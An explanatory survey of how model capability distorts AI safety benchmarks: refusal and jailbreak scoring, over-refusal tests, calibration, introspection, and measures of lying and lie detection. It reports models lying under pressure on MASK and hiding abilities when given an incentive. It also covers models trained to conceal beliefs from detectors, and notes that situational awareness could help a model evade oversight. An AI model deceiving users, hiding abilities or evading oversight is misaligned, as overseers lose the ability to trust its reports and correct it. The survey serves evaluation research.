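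In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with at most four billion parameters, mostly on benchmarks that give a safe answer 1, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a harmful one 0. On AirBench, whose prompts come from regulations and company policies, GPT-2 Small (2019) scored higher than the much more capable Llama 3.2-3B (2024).

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
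| Judged safe | 24% | 50% |
| Judged ambiguous | 69% | 7% |
| Judged harmful | 7% | 43% |
| Score with half marks for ambiguous answers | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Score with ambiguous answers counted as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Score with ambiguous answers left out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 Small produces less harmful text, but mostly because little of what it produces makes sense. The "safe" label on 24% of its answers is also doubtful, because the label is supposed to mean a refusal and GPT-2 Small was never trained to refuse anything. The judge may have read rambling text as safe.

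Across the benchmarks, ambiguous verdicts were more common when answers were less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Models trained to follow instructions got fewer ambiguous verdicts (correlation −0.49). The correlation with parameter count was weaker (−0.27) and could be due to chance, so ambiguity seems more closely related to the quality of a model's output than to its size. The prompts matter too. Across 16 models, the judge called 55% of answers ambiguous on HarmBench but only 6% on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts.

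Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by the share of answers that aren't ambiguous. This gives GPT-2 Small 0.18 and Llama 3.2-3B 0.49, which is a more plausible order if the aim is to measure refusal. But the penalty favors fluent models, so higher capability now raises the score instead of lowering it. They offer the adjusted score as a diagnostic and don't claim it measures safety accurately.

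### Separating willingness from usefulness

Jailbreak research has a similar problem, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader that rates both things. It records whether the model refused (1 if it did, 0 if not) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) states it, is

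score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2

A refusal always gets 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, while a vague one rated 2 and 3 gets 0.375.

Under the grader's instructions, an answer counts as a refusal if it has no relevant content or no specific information that would help, so gibberish also gets 0. This is right for measuring harm, but it makes the refusal component a poor measure of restraint in weak models.

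*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found StrongREJECT among the strongest graders on two data sets and credits its separate scoring of refusal and quality. Graders did noticeably worse on the data set that contained no refusals, so spotting a refusal seems easier than telling whether an answer would really help someone do harm.

A convincing answer can also be wrong, and few graders know enough to check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

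tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak)/baseline accuracy

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it directly. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while some jailbreaks barely reduced it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation across jailbreaks between how often a model answered and how much accuracy it lost. A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful the remaining answers are.

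They also found that the tax was about as high for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested stronger models and found that the tax shrinks substantially as models become more capable. The later result is the better guide to current models, and it suggests that useless answers after a jailbreak are becoming rarer, so a safety score that counts them as safe will get worse even if models refuse just as often.

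### Scores that need no judgement to win

A program that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so researchers built tests of over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) includes 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates harmless prompts of this kind automatically and in large numbers. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer is possible, as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

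When Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, every model refused between 83% and 100% of the unsafe prompts, so this half of the test barely distinguished between them. Refusals of the harmless prompts ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 60% of them, also had the second-best safety score on AgentHarm. But indiscriminate refusal doesn't seem to explain the AgentHarm ranking as a whole, because the correlation between AgentHarm safety and over-refusal across 17 models was −0.01 after adjusting for capability.

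Over-refusal scores may also depend on capability. *XSTest* attributes over-refusal to models being too sensitive to particular words, and a model that understands the whole sentence should be better at recognizing that a prompt is harmless. But the evidence for this is thin. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between capability and answering the harmless prompts, which is compatible with no relation.

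A model that always gives the same answer can also do well on tests of whether it recognises danger. Always answering "unsafe" does well on R-Judge because models are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). Precision is the share of records called unsafe that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is perfect.

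Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision is π. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

On R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so the unsafe share π is 0.527, and a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Five real models score lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five tell safe records from unsafe ones better than chance.

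F1 barely separates two other models that treat harmless records very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% because it called nearly everything unsafe. Yet o3-mini's F1 is 0.702, and the published figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to the 0.5 that a program gets by always answering "unsafe".

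### Reporting the parts separately

The obvious remedy is to report three numbers: how often a model attempts harmful tasks, how well it completes the ones it attempts, and how well it does on similar harmless tasks. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use the web, reports both refusals and completed harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer harmful tasks than other models.

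AgentHarm provides all three numbers because every malicious task has a harmless counterpart. The counterpart to the fake passport task is emailing a consulate to report a lost passport. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless ones. It was clearly able to do the harmful tasks, so its low harm score without the jailbreak must have come mostly from refusing.

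Measuring refusals and failed attempts separately can also show why a safeguard lowers performance on harmless tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested several defences on AgentHarm and found that all of them tended to make agents refuse harmless tasks. Much of the drop in performance on those tasks came from refusals rather than failed attempts. A developer might fix the refusals by adjusting the defence, whereas more failed attempts would mean that the defence had damaged the agent's skills.

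The same paper then combines the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the harmless-task score and one minus the harm score. An agent that refuses everything gets 0, which is an improvement on a refusal-only test. But the score still depends on capability. An agent that does no harm and completes a share *b* of the harmless tasks gets 2*b*/(1 + *b*), so raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its score from 0.67 to 0.95, even though it does no harm in either case.

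Reporting the parts separately has limits too. A model that refuses often leaves few attempts to study. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B's responses were harmful in all 23 cases where it called a tool for a harmful request, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 85.7%. The attempts also aren't a random sample of the requests. A cautious model may attempt only the mildest ones, so its completion rate can cover quite different tasks from that of a model that rarely refuses.

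Some failed attempts show restraint rather than a lack of skill. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes began a harmful task and then did something harmless instead, such as writing a tweet that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. A tester who counts only refusals and completions could easily record this restraint as incompetence.

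## Why do measures of self-knowledge rise with accuracy?

A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong can warn its users, so developers often treat self-knowledge as a safety property. The term covers at least three abilities of a model: knowing which of its answers are right, predicting its own behaviour, and knowing facts about itself and its situation. More capable models tend to score higher on tests of all three, but for different reasons.

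### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common way to score calibration is the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the model's confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and only one of them measures calibration. Take all the answers that a model gives with the same confidence *c*, and let *a* be the share of them that are right. Since *c* − *y* = (*c* − *a*) + (*a* − *y*), squaring gives

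(*c* − *y*)² = (*c* − *a*)² + 2(*c* − *a*)(*a* − *y*) + (*a* − *y*)²

The middle term averages to zero, because *c* − *a* is the same for every answer in the group and *a* − *y* averages to zero. The last term averages to *a*(1 − *a*), the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the confidence levels gives

Brier score = average of (*c* − *a*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

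The (*c* − *a*)² part is the calibration error. The *a*(1 − *a*) part, called refinement, shrinks as a model gets closer to always being right. Four invented models show how one part can be large while the other is small.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| X | 90% | Always 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
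| Y | 60% | 90% on half its answers, 30% on the rest, right at those rates | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Z | 60% | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

W and X are both perfectly calibrated, but X has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. X also scores better than Y, even though Y's confidence, unlike X's, helps a user decide which answers to trust.

Ren and colleagues found this problem in real models. Among chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with Brier score (oriented so that higher is better) but only 0.201 with root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration part. The pattern was similar in base models (0.986 and 0.025) and image classifiers (0.985 and 0.152). With 26 chat models, the 95% interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.20 to 0.55, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself,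 but the other two results make it more convincing.

Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy may barely change, but recommend RMS calibration error for comparing different models. Expected calibration error, a closely related measure, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

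These measures mostly remove the influence of accuracy, but a model can get a perfect score on them without any useful self-knowledge. W and X each give their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, so their calibration error is zero, but a user can't use that confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right. Z, which is based on an example in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), has a very poor expected calibration error of 0.38, yet anyone who noticed the pattern in its confidence could tell its right answers from its wrong ones every time.

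### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Z has an ability that X lacks, which psychologists call type-2 sensitivity. It is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Type-1 performance is how well they do the task itself.

The usual way to measure it is the type-2 ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). The tester picks a confidence threshold and calculates the hit rate, which is the share of right answers with confidence above the threshold, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers above it. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical.

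The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. W and X get 0.5, the same as guessing, while Y gets 0.81 and Z gets 1. Adding ten points to every confidence rating would leave the area unchanged, so general overconfidence doesn't affect it.

Accuracy affects how well people can tell which of their answers are right. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who is guessing on a two-choice task. Half of the answers are right by luck, so the guesser has no way to tell which ones. Someone who usually has good evidence can notice the few occasions when it was weak.

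In the standard signal detection model, each two-choice question gives the observer a noisy piece of evidence. An ideal observer picks the likelier option and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the line between the two options. Confidence can then be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the area under the ROC curve measures how well this works. If the noise is normally distributed, the area is about 0.58 for an ideal observer who gets 60% of the questions right and about 0.86 for one who gets 90% right. Both observers use their evidence perfectly, so the gap comes entirely from the quality of the evidence.

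People show the same pattern. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared easy and hard versions of the same tasks in three large data sets. The area under the type-2 curve averaged 2.29 standard deviations higher on the easy versions, although there was little reason to think that people's insight into their own answers had changed.

These ideal figures assume all the questions are equally hard. On a set that mixes famous facts with obscure ones, a model with 60% accuracy can score far better than 0.58 by giving lower confidence on the obscure ones. This helps the user, but it may only require identifying which questions are hard for everyone.

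Psychologists correct for this by comparing type-2 sensitivity with what an ideal observer could achieve at the same type-1 performance, using measures called meta-*d*′ and M-ratio. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach for language models whenever possible. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) adjusted for accuracy differently and found that the least accurate model it tested had the most informative confidence, so a less accurate model doesn't always have less insight into its answers.

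### Hallucination and saying "I don't know"

Hallucination tests usually count confident wrong answers, while abstention tests measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Both depend on how much the model knows. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 10. Another knows 50, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong. The second model hallucinates twice as often, even though it declines 60% of the questions it can't answer and the first declines none.

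An obvious correction is to compare models only on the questions that each one can't answer. To find them, the tester has to make each model attempt every question. The comparison may still be unfair, because the few questions that a knowledgeable model can't answer are probably harder or more misleading than the many that a weaker model can't.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, collected the data needed for such comparisons. They asked models trivia questions and, in a fresh conversation, asked whether the model knew each answer. They also calculated a type-2 version of *d*′, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate after both are converted to standard normal units.

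| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.7% | 85.2% | 93.2% | 50.4% |
| Claimed to know the answer | 96.3% | 92.6% | 82.2% | 36.2% |
| Claim matched the result | 90.7% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Wrong when it claimed to know | 6.7% | 12.3% | 4.4% | 33.3% |
| Type-2 *d*′ | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Gemini has the best match between claims and results, but mainly because it is usually right and nearly always claims to know. The published figures imply that it claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Claude's claims better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, at 84% and 53%. All three commercial models' claims would have matched their results more often if they had claimed to know every answer.

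Error rates on the questions a model claims to know are just as misleading. If each model answered only those questions, Gemini would be wrong about a fifth as often as Qwen. But Gemini's error rate would fall only from 7.3% to 6.7%, while Qwen's would fall from 49.6% to 33.3%. Qwen's larger reduction doesn't show better judgement, because Qwen would also decline nearly two-thirds of the questions, including many it could have answered, and the two models' type-2 *d*′ values are close.

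Fleming and Lau explain that type-2 *d*′ wrongly assumes confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, so a general tendency to say yes can still affect it. Small differences between models with very different rates of saying yes are therefore hard to interpret.

Training can change type-2 sensitivity without making a model more accurate. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to make its claims match its results, and its type-2 *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one point. They also taught models invented facts before this training, to test whether the models were only reacting to how familiar a question looked. The models also got better at judging what they knew about those facts.

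Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their literature review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that general ability still influences scores on benchmarks of this kind. They also describe evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at assessing them, so accuracy and self-knowledge don't always rise together.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

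Questions about what a model would do in some situation also test general skill. The model has to understand the hypothetical, and often the easiest way to predict a competent model's answer is to work out the right one. A model asked for the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 needs only arithmetic to predict "6".

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) controlled for capability by having models predict one another. It fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted features of the first model's responses to new prompts, such as the second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. If capability explained success, the stronger model should have predicted both models better than the weaker one did.

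| | Predicted by Llama 3.1 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Behaviour of GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself best, so a general difference in capability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The advantage was limited to simple cases, though. When the behaviour involved a long output, such as a film review, models did no better than always guessing the most common response. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which matters more for safety. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would switch its answer under pressure, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would. Without the comparison to GPT-4o, a tester might have taken Llama's accuracy as evidence of self-knowledge.

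Capability may still affect whether the advantage exists at all. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and Binder and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to do the necessary reasoning.

Similarity could also explain the advantage. GPT-4o differs from Llama, and a near-copy of Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. The study measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

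In Song and colleagues' study, models answered grammar questions well, but their answers did not match their own probabilities detectably better than they matched the probabilities of similar models. The models seem to have answered from what they knew about English. Larger models' answers agreed better with larger models' probabilities, so a test that didn't control for similarity between models could have made introspection appear to improve with size.

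The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because Song and colleagues used different tasks and didn't train their models to predict themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned. Lindsey doesn't think these results show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

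More recent evidence comes from models' explanations of their decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain it. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 80% to 86% scores 0.3.

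Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. To control for capability, Mayne and colleagues also had other models that gave the same answers, including stronger models, explain the same decisions. The models' own explanations were still more useful. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones, which suggests that capability matters mainly for weak models.

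Even strong models sometimes gave misleading explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, even though that required active intervention.

### Facts about oneself and one's situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether models know what they are and understand their circumstances. It has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models must answer questions and follow instructions, so they can lose points by misunderstanding a task as well as by lacking self-knowledge.

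A model can also answer some questions about itself without introspection. Binder and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o identifying itself as GPT-4o, which it could do using information from its training data or prompt. Two equally capable models could therefore get different scores because only one model's developer included that information.

One of the tests that Laine and colleagues ran avoids much of this problem. It gives a model a scenario where two decision rules fit equally well and asks which one it would follow, so the model can't answer by working out which rule is correct. Lindsey reports that every model did only marginally better than chance. When Binder and colleagues tried their self-prediction models on the dataset, the models improved on a task about predicting their next words, which resembled their training, but didn't improve consistently on the other tasks.

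A higher score isn't necessarily safer, either. Binder and colleagues warn that situational awareness could help a model get around human oversight.

### Reporting what happens inside the model

Some researchers test introspection by asking a model about its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In one design, the prompt contains claims that contradict what the model learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model has to predict, from labelled examples, whether the prompt's claim or the belief it learned in training is stronger in its activations.

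Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, checked whether this test requires introspection. They trained a simple classifier that saw only numerical codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted Llama 3 70B's labels correctly 50% of the time and Gemma 3 27B's 57% of the time, while the models themselves scored 46% and 48%. Better scores on this test may therefore just reflect a better ability to learn patterns from examples.

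In another design, researchers alter the activations directly and test whether the model detects the change. The text stays the same, so the model can't do better by reading it more carefully. But Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported tampering when there was none and an unusual prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may be detecting that something is odd without detecting that it happened inside them.

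*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., 2026) tracked this ability through the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers altered the model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answers.

| | After 8.4 billion training tokens | Finished base model |
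|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the activations | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Model's own answer (chance is 11.1%) | 11.1% | 89.6% |

A classifier could already read the location easily from the activations early in training, so the model's later improvement came from getting better at reporting it. The model might have become better at introspection, or just better at understanding the question and using information it already had. The classifier's success doesn't show that the model relies on the same information. The result also depends heavily on which layer the researchers alter. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time.

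## How does capability affect measures of deception and its detection?

A person who says something false may be lying or mistaken. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so checking whether a statement is true is not enough to identify one.

| | States what it believes | Contradicts what it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is true | Honest and right | Lying and wrong |
| Belief is false | Honest but wrong | Lying, but possibly right by accident |

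An accuracy test marks a model wrong whether it is ignorant or dishonest. The questions are usually neutral and give the model no reason to lie, so most wrong answers come from ignorance, and a more knowledgeable model looks more honest. This is one reason scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlate so strongly with capability.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticises Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models for describing tests of "accurate and factual information" as honesty evaluations.

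### How MASK separates lies from errors

MASK is designed to measure what a model believes and then check whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

1. Give the model a prompt that makes a false statement tempting without telling it to lie. For example, the model might play a press officer whose employer would be embarrassed by the truth.
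2. Ask about the same proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, ask two further, indirect questions. If the model doesn't know or its answers are inconsistent, record that it has no belief.
3. Have a judge model work out which answer each response commits to. If the response under pressure doesn't commit to one, record it as evasive.
4. Compare the answers. The model lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and its belief is accurate if it matches the known answer.

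The labels are reasonably accurate. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had just lied, and its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

| | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
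| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o know roughly the same number of the answers, but GPT-4o lies far more often. An accuracy test would not show this difference.

Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have higher accuracy but lower honesty scores. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of examples on which the model lied. Training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score (95% interval about −0.80 to −0.28).

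### Models without stable beliefs

The honesty score counts every example without a lie equally, whether the model told the truth, avoided the question or had no belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B therefore has the highest honesty score of the 32 models in the published results (86.9%), although it was explicitly honest less often than any other.

Suppose two models each lie on 60% of the propositions about which they have a stable belief. The weaker model has a stable belief about 40% of the propositions and the stronger one about 90%. The weaker model then lies on 24% of all examples (0.4 × 0.6) and the stronger one on 54% (0.9 × 0.6), so their honesty scores are 76% and 46%, even though they are equally willing to lie.

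Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they recalculated the scores without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between compute and honesty weakened but stayed negative. They conclude that as models learn more, they tend to lie about the additional things they know rather than answer honestly or refuse.

The published results suggest that much of the tendency for more accurate models to lie more often comes from the weakest models. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of lies is 0.55. The 11 models with accuracy of 60% or below lied on 26% of examples on average, compared with 43% for the other 21. Among those 21, the correlation is −0.21, which is compatible with no relation.

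Dropping the examples on which a model has no belief also means that models are scored on different questions. Suppose that 40 of 100 propositions are famous facts and 60 are obscure ones. Two models each lie about 30% of the famous facts they know and 70% of the obscure ones they know, perhaps because a lie about an obscure fact is harder to catch. If the weaker model knows only the famous facts and the stronger model knows all 100, the weaker model lies in 30% of its remaining examples and the stronger model in 54%.

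A tester could avoid this by comparing models only on propositions that all of them have stable beliefs about. But if one of the models is very weak, few propositions will be left, and most will be famous facts. The tester could also put the relevant facts in the prompt, as one of MASK's six scenario types does. The models then don't need to know the facts beforehand, although a weak one may still misread them.

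Weak models may also contradict themselves by chance. When the seven least accurate models on MASK had a belief and gave a clear answer under pressure, they were scored as lying 44% to 52% of the time. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would score about 50%. The consistency checks should remove many random answers, but some of these "lies" may still be noise.

This noise matters more when researchers run the same pressure prompt ten times and count a lie in any run. The lie rate then rises from 13.1% to 35.8% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 26.6% to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An erratic model gets ten chances to contradict itself, so low capability can make a model look less honest on this measure. After excluding examples without a belief, Ren and colleagues found no correlation between this measure and compute.

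Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give direct evidence that random errors can be mistaken for lies. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families, some of them based on MASK scenarios. At first, they counted a model as sycophantic if its answer moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But hints sometimes changed answers at random, and the rule counted random changes towards the user's opinion as lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, about a quarter of them changed.

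Even with the revised labels, Hopkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and lying. Larger models generally lied less, the opposite of the trend on MASK. The lie rate fell from 23.8% for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 20.1% for the 235-billion one, but rose from 25.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 41.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. The type of scenario mattered more than size, and every model lied in over 76% of the cases that gave it an incentive to hide an ability.

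### When is the absence of lies informative?

A weak model may never deceive anyone because it can't. To deceive, it has to know the truth, notice that a falsehood would help, and state the falsehood convincingly. If it can't do one of these, its measured rate of deception will be zero whatever its propensity to deceive. Psychologists call this a floor effect.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which limited capability may have exposed an attempt to deceive. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably looking for a compromise between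 refusing and following the instruction. But they also consider it possible that the model was trying to deceive the user and couldn't suppress its habit of adding a disclaimer, in which case a more capable model would succeed.

A tester can check for a floor effect by adding two control conditions. In one, the tester asks the question neutrally to see whether the model knows the answer. In the other, the tester explicitly tells the model to lie to see whether it can produce a convincing falsehood. If the model reliably does both but stays honest when it merely has a reason to lie, the result is evidence about its propensity to deceive.

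The controls also help show how strong this evidence is. Suppose a model tells no lies in 100 tempting situations. The upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of successful lies is then about 3%. If it lies successfully 95% of the time when told to, the upper limit on its willingness to lie is also about 3% (0.03/0.95). If it succeeds only 5% of the time when told to, the limit is about 59%, so the absence of lies is very weak evidence that the model is unwilling to lie.

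This calculation assumes that lying is equally difficult in both conditions, but it is probably easier when a model is told to lie, because the model doesn't have to notice an opportunity or work out what the other person will believe. Passing the control therefore shows that a model can tell a simple lie, but not that it could carry out a complicated deception on its own initiative.

### What does a lie detector's accuracy depend on?

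Researchers also study deception by testing whether a detector can catch it. The detector might be a language model that reads the conversation, or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations of the model being judged. Its measured accuracy depends on its own ability, the ability of the judged model, and whether the statements labeled as lies were lies rather than mistakes. If all three change at once, a better result could mean a better detector, lies that are easier to detect, or more accurate labels.

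Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at how the capability of the judged model affects detection. Working at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), they gave 31 models of between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters trivia questions with various instructions to lie or be honest. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Then they tried four detectors:

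- a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer but not the instruction to lie;
- a probe trained on activations from true and false statements under honest and deceptive instructions;
- a probe trained on activations at the moment when the model answers the question "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

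All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models, with correlations between accuracy and capability from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge was the same for every model, so its higher accuracy on more capable models can't come from a more capable judge. The two probes and the classifier had to be retrained for each model, so their higher accuracy could also come from better training data.

Mislabelled answers may also explain part of the trend. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-playing prompt can lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its false answer isn't a lie. If this happened in a fifth of the answers labelled as lies, a perfect detector would correctly classify them as honest and appear to miss 20% of the lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and honest answers, would be 0.90 instead of 1. If weaker models are more easily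 confused in this way, detectors will score lower on them even if they detect real lies equally well.

The results also depended heavily on how the models came to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained two similar 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide particular beliefs or behaviours, producing 13 versions with roughly the same capability. But training a model to say false things doesn't guarantee that it believes otherwise, so they looked for signs of the hidden belief in its reasoning and in unrelated tasks.

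One version, for instance, was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it wrote the feminine "je suis allée". Across such tests, the versions of the older Qwen model with a hidden belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time, compared with 78% for those of the newer model.

On these trained liars, the median balanced accuracy of the probe based on true and false statements fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. The "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and the classifier from 0.85 to 0.50. The judge did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. A detector that works well on capable models told to lie may therefore fail on equally capable models trained to lie.

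Some of this drop comes from the subject of the lie rather than the training. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender, the "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, but the other probe and the classifier were already close to chance.

Hopkins and colleagues also varied the detector's ability. They asked each model whether it had lied, or showed it the transcript and asked whether "the AI" had lied. Qwen3-235B separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the question and the type of lie, and smaller models were near chance. But each model judged its own transcripts, so a larger model could have scored higher either because it was better at detecting lies or because its lies were more obvious.

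| Test | Detector | Judged model | Evidence that it knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, instructed lies | Judge fixed, others retrained for each model | 31 models of very different ability | Correct answer to a neutral question |
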